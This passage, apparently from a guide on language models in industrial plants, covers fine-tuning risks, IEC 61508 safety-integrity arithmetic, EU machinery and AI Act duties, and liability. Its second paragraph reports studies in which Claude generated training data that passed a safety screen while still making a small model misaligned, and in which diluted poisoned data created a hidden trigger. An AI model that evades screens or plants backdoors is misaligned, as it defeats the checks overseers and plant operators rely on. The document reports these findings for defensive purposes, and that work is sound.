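Fine-tuning can weaken any safety training the base model had. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that this can happen even when the training examples are harmless. An industrial model that stops refusing dangerous requests may matter less than a public chatbot that does, because few people can reach it. The bigger worry in a plant is a training example that teaches the model a wrong habit, whether someone added it by accident or on purpose.

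Screening training examples helps but doesn't remove the risk. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) had Anthropic's Claude write training data for a small research model and test it repeatedly against a safety screen. Claude eventually produced data that passed the screen and still made the small model misaligned. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that tampered examples with little effect by themselves can create a hidden trigger when clean, contrasting examples are added. A plant therefore can't count on its own good examples to cancel out bad ones from a public dataset.

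Compiling and simulating the training examples could miss a program that misbehaves only on a rare combination of inputs, so knowing where each example came from is a better defence. A plant can record each example's source, restrict who may add examples, and store a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for the training set and the finished adapter. With a hosted model, the same risk exists in the provider's training data, which the customer can't inspect.

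### Functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people from harm. Machine builders mostly use its machinery counterparts, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function that acts often must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

A language model that is 97% accurate and issues a command every ten seconds makes about 11 errors an hour. Even if only one error in 10,000 were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be about 1,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Better accuracy alone wouldn't solve the problem, because for software the standard mainly requires a traceable development process, from a written specification through design to tests, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Neither small nor large models can therefore serve as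 the protective function itself.

The standard also covers tools whose output ends up in the safety program, such as compilers, so it would cover a model used to write that program. It requires evidence that the tool works as specified and a record of the version used. A local model at least has a fixed version, which a hosted one may not. Neither comes with the evidence, so an engineer would have to verify the generated code as thoroughly as a trainee's. Rockwell avoids the issue by not letting its Copilot change safety-related code.

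A model that only runs the ordinary controls can still make an existing safety system inadequate. If dangerous situations arise rarely,

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the safety function has failed

where a demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. Suppose a protective device fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average, and the plant tests it every year. At a random moment the chance that it has failed is about 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, which meets SIL 2 for rare demands. If the old controller caused one demand in ten years, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.005, or one accident in 2,000 years.

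If a language model takes over the commands and sends a dangerous one each week, a dangerous command will almost always arrive between a failure of the device and the next yearly test. Nearly every device failure then leads to an accident, so the accident rate rises 20-fold, to about one in 100 years, with the same device. IEC 61508 uses a different scale for devices that face more than one demand a year, and on that scale this device would meet only SIL 1. The plant's safety engineer therefore needs an estimate of how often a model will trigger the safety system before it sends commands, which the accuracy tests of tuned models don't provide.

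### The EU's rules for machines and models

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text, according to IBF Solutions). The regulation covers software and protection against tampering as well as guards and brakes. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a tuned model with fixed weights.

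The EU AI Act originally added its own duties for high-risk systems to those in the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of that part of the Act. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should then need one assessment of the machine and its AI together. Until those requirements exist, the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules apply in full.

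These requirements will apply only to AI that counts as a safety component and to machines that are themselves high-risk AI systems. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's preamble excludes systems meant only for user assistance, automation or performance optimisation, so the requirements should not apply to a code assistant or a model that reads work orders. A model that moves a robot arm is harder to classify, because its purpose is automation but its failure might injure someone. An independent safety system that stops the arm in time would strengthen the case that the model is not a safety component.

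The Act lists safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity infrastructure as high-risk uses in their own right, and those duties start on 2 December 2027. It allows an exception for a system that merely prepares a person's decision. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), pointing an operator to relevant data can qualify for the exception, but making a specific recommendation does not. An assistant that finds the right manual page could therefore qualify, while one that recommends a valve setting might not.

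According to Mayer Brown, the draft treats a system as high-risk if its provider advertises it for broad use without excluding high-risk uses. A vendor of a plant assistant should therefore state which uses are excluded. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) states that a type of system already on the market before the start date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as such a change.

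Fine-tuning a general-purpose model rarely makes a plant operator responsible for the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Its duties then cover only the modification. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this threshold is only an indicator of the underlying test, which is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

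For ordinary models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold at a third of 10²³ calculations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Industrial fine-tuning falls well below it:

| Training run | Upper estimate of calculations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ten hours on one card | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning by Chebbi and Kolade, six days on four processors | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 6% |

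The estimates generously assume that each processor performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second without a pause. The Commission's interpretation, in its July 2025 guidelines, is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A plant's choice of base model affects how much it can learn about the model. Providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, but the European Commission notes that developers of free, open-source models may be exempt. Exempt developers must still publish a summary of their training data.

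Some smaller duties apply whatever the model's size or location. A company that uses AI must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, although the 2026 amendment does not require any particular level of understanding. Providers must also mark generated text in a machine-readable way, and those with systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to do so. The Commission's guidelines may allow an exception for strictly technical industrial output that only a few professionals see and that stays inside the company. Control code delivered to a customer may not qualify.

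### Who answers for a fault

If an assistant writes a program with the timer fault described earlier, an engineer approves it, and a clamp closes on a technician's hand, the employer's duty to provide safe equipment does not depend on who or what wrote the program. The Machinery Regulation also treats the plant as the manufacturer of the modified machine if the plant's change created a new hazard that the original manufacturer had not foreseen and the machine now needs extra protective measures. Both rules apply whether the plant uses a small fine-tuned model or a large general one.

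What differs is whether the plant can recover anything from someone else. Contracts vary, but the usual position is roughly this:

| What went wrong | Hosted large model | Small model from an equipment vendor | Small model the plant tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved program contains an error | Plant | Plant, unless the vendor promised more | Plant |
| Flaw in the model's software | Provider, up to a cap | Vendor, under the purchase contract | Plant |
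| Data leak | Provider, for its own servers | Plant, unless the vendor's software was at fault | Plant |
| Model unavailable | Provider, often only a credit on the bill | Plant, with the vendor's support | Plant |

Software contracts often limit the provider's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. By the earlier estimate, a plant with fifty engineers using GPT-6.2 Sol pays about $176 a month, so the cap would be about $2,100, less than many spare parts cost. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 exclude the developer's liability as far as the law allows. A plant has a better chance of compensation with a vendor's model, if it negotiates terms on accuracy and repair before signing.

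Injured people can claim separately under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. They must show a defect and the harm it caused, but not negligence. The directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a plant can't use it to recover the cost of a broken press or a lost week of production. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such a model into a product it sells is still liable for that product.

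In any dispute, the plant will need to show what the model received, what it produced and who approved the result. A local model makes part of this easier, because the plant can keep the exact weights and software and replay the request. With a hosted model, the version that produced the answer may no longer exist when someone investigates, so the plant has to record each prompt, answer, model name and date at the time of use.
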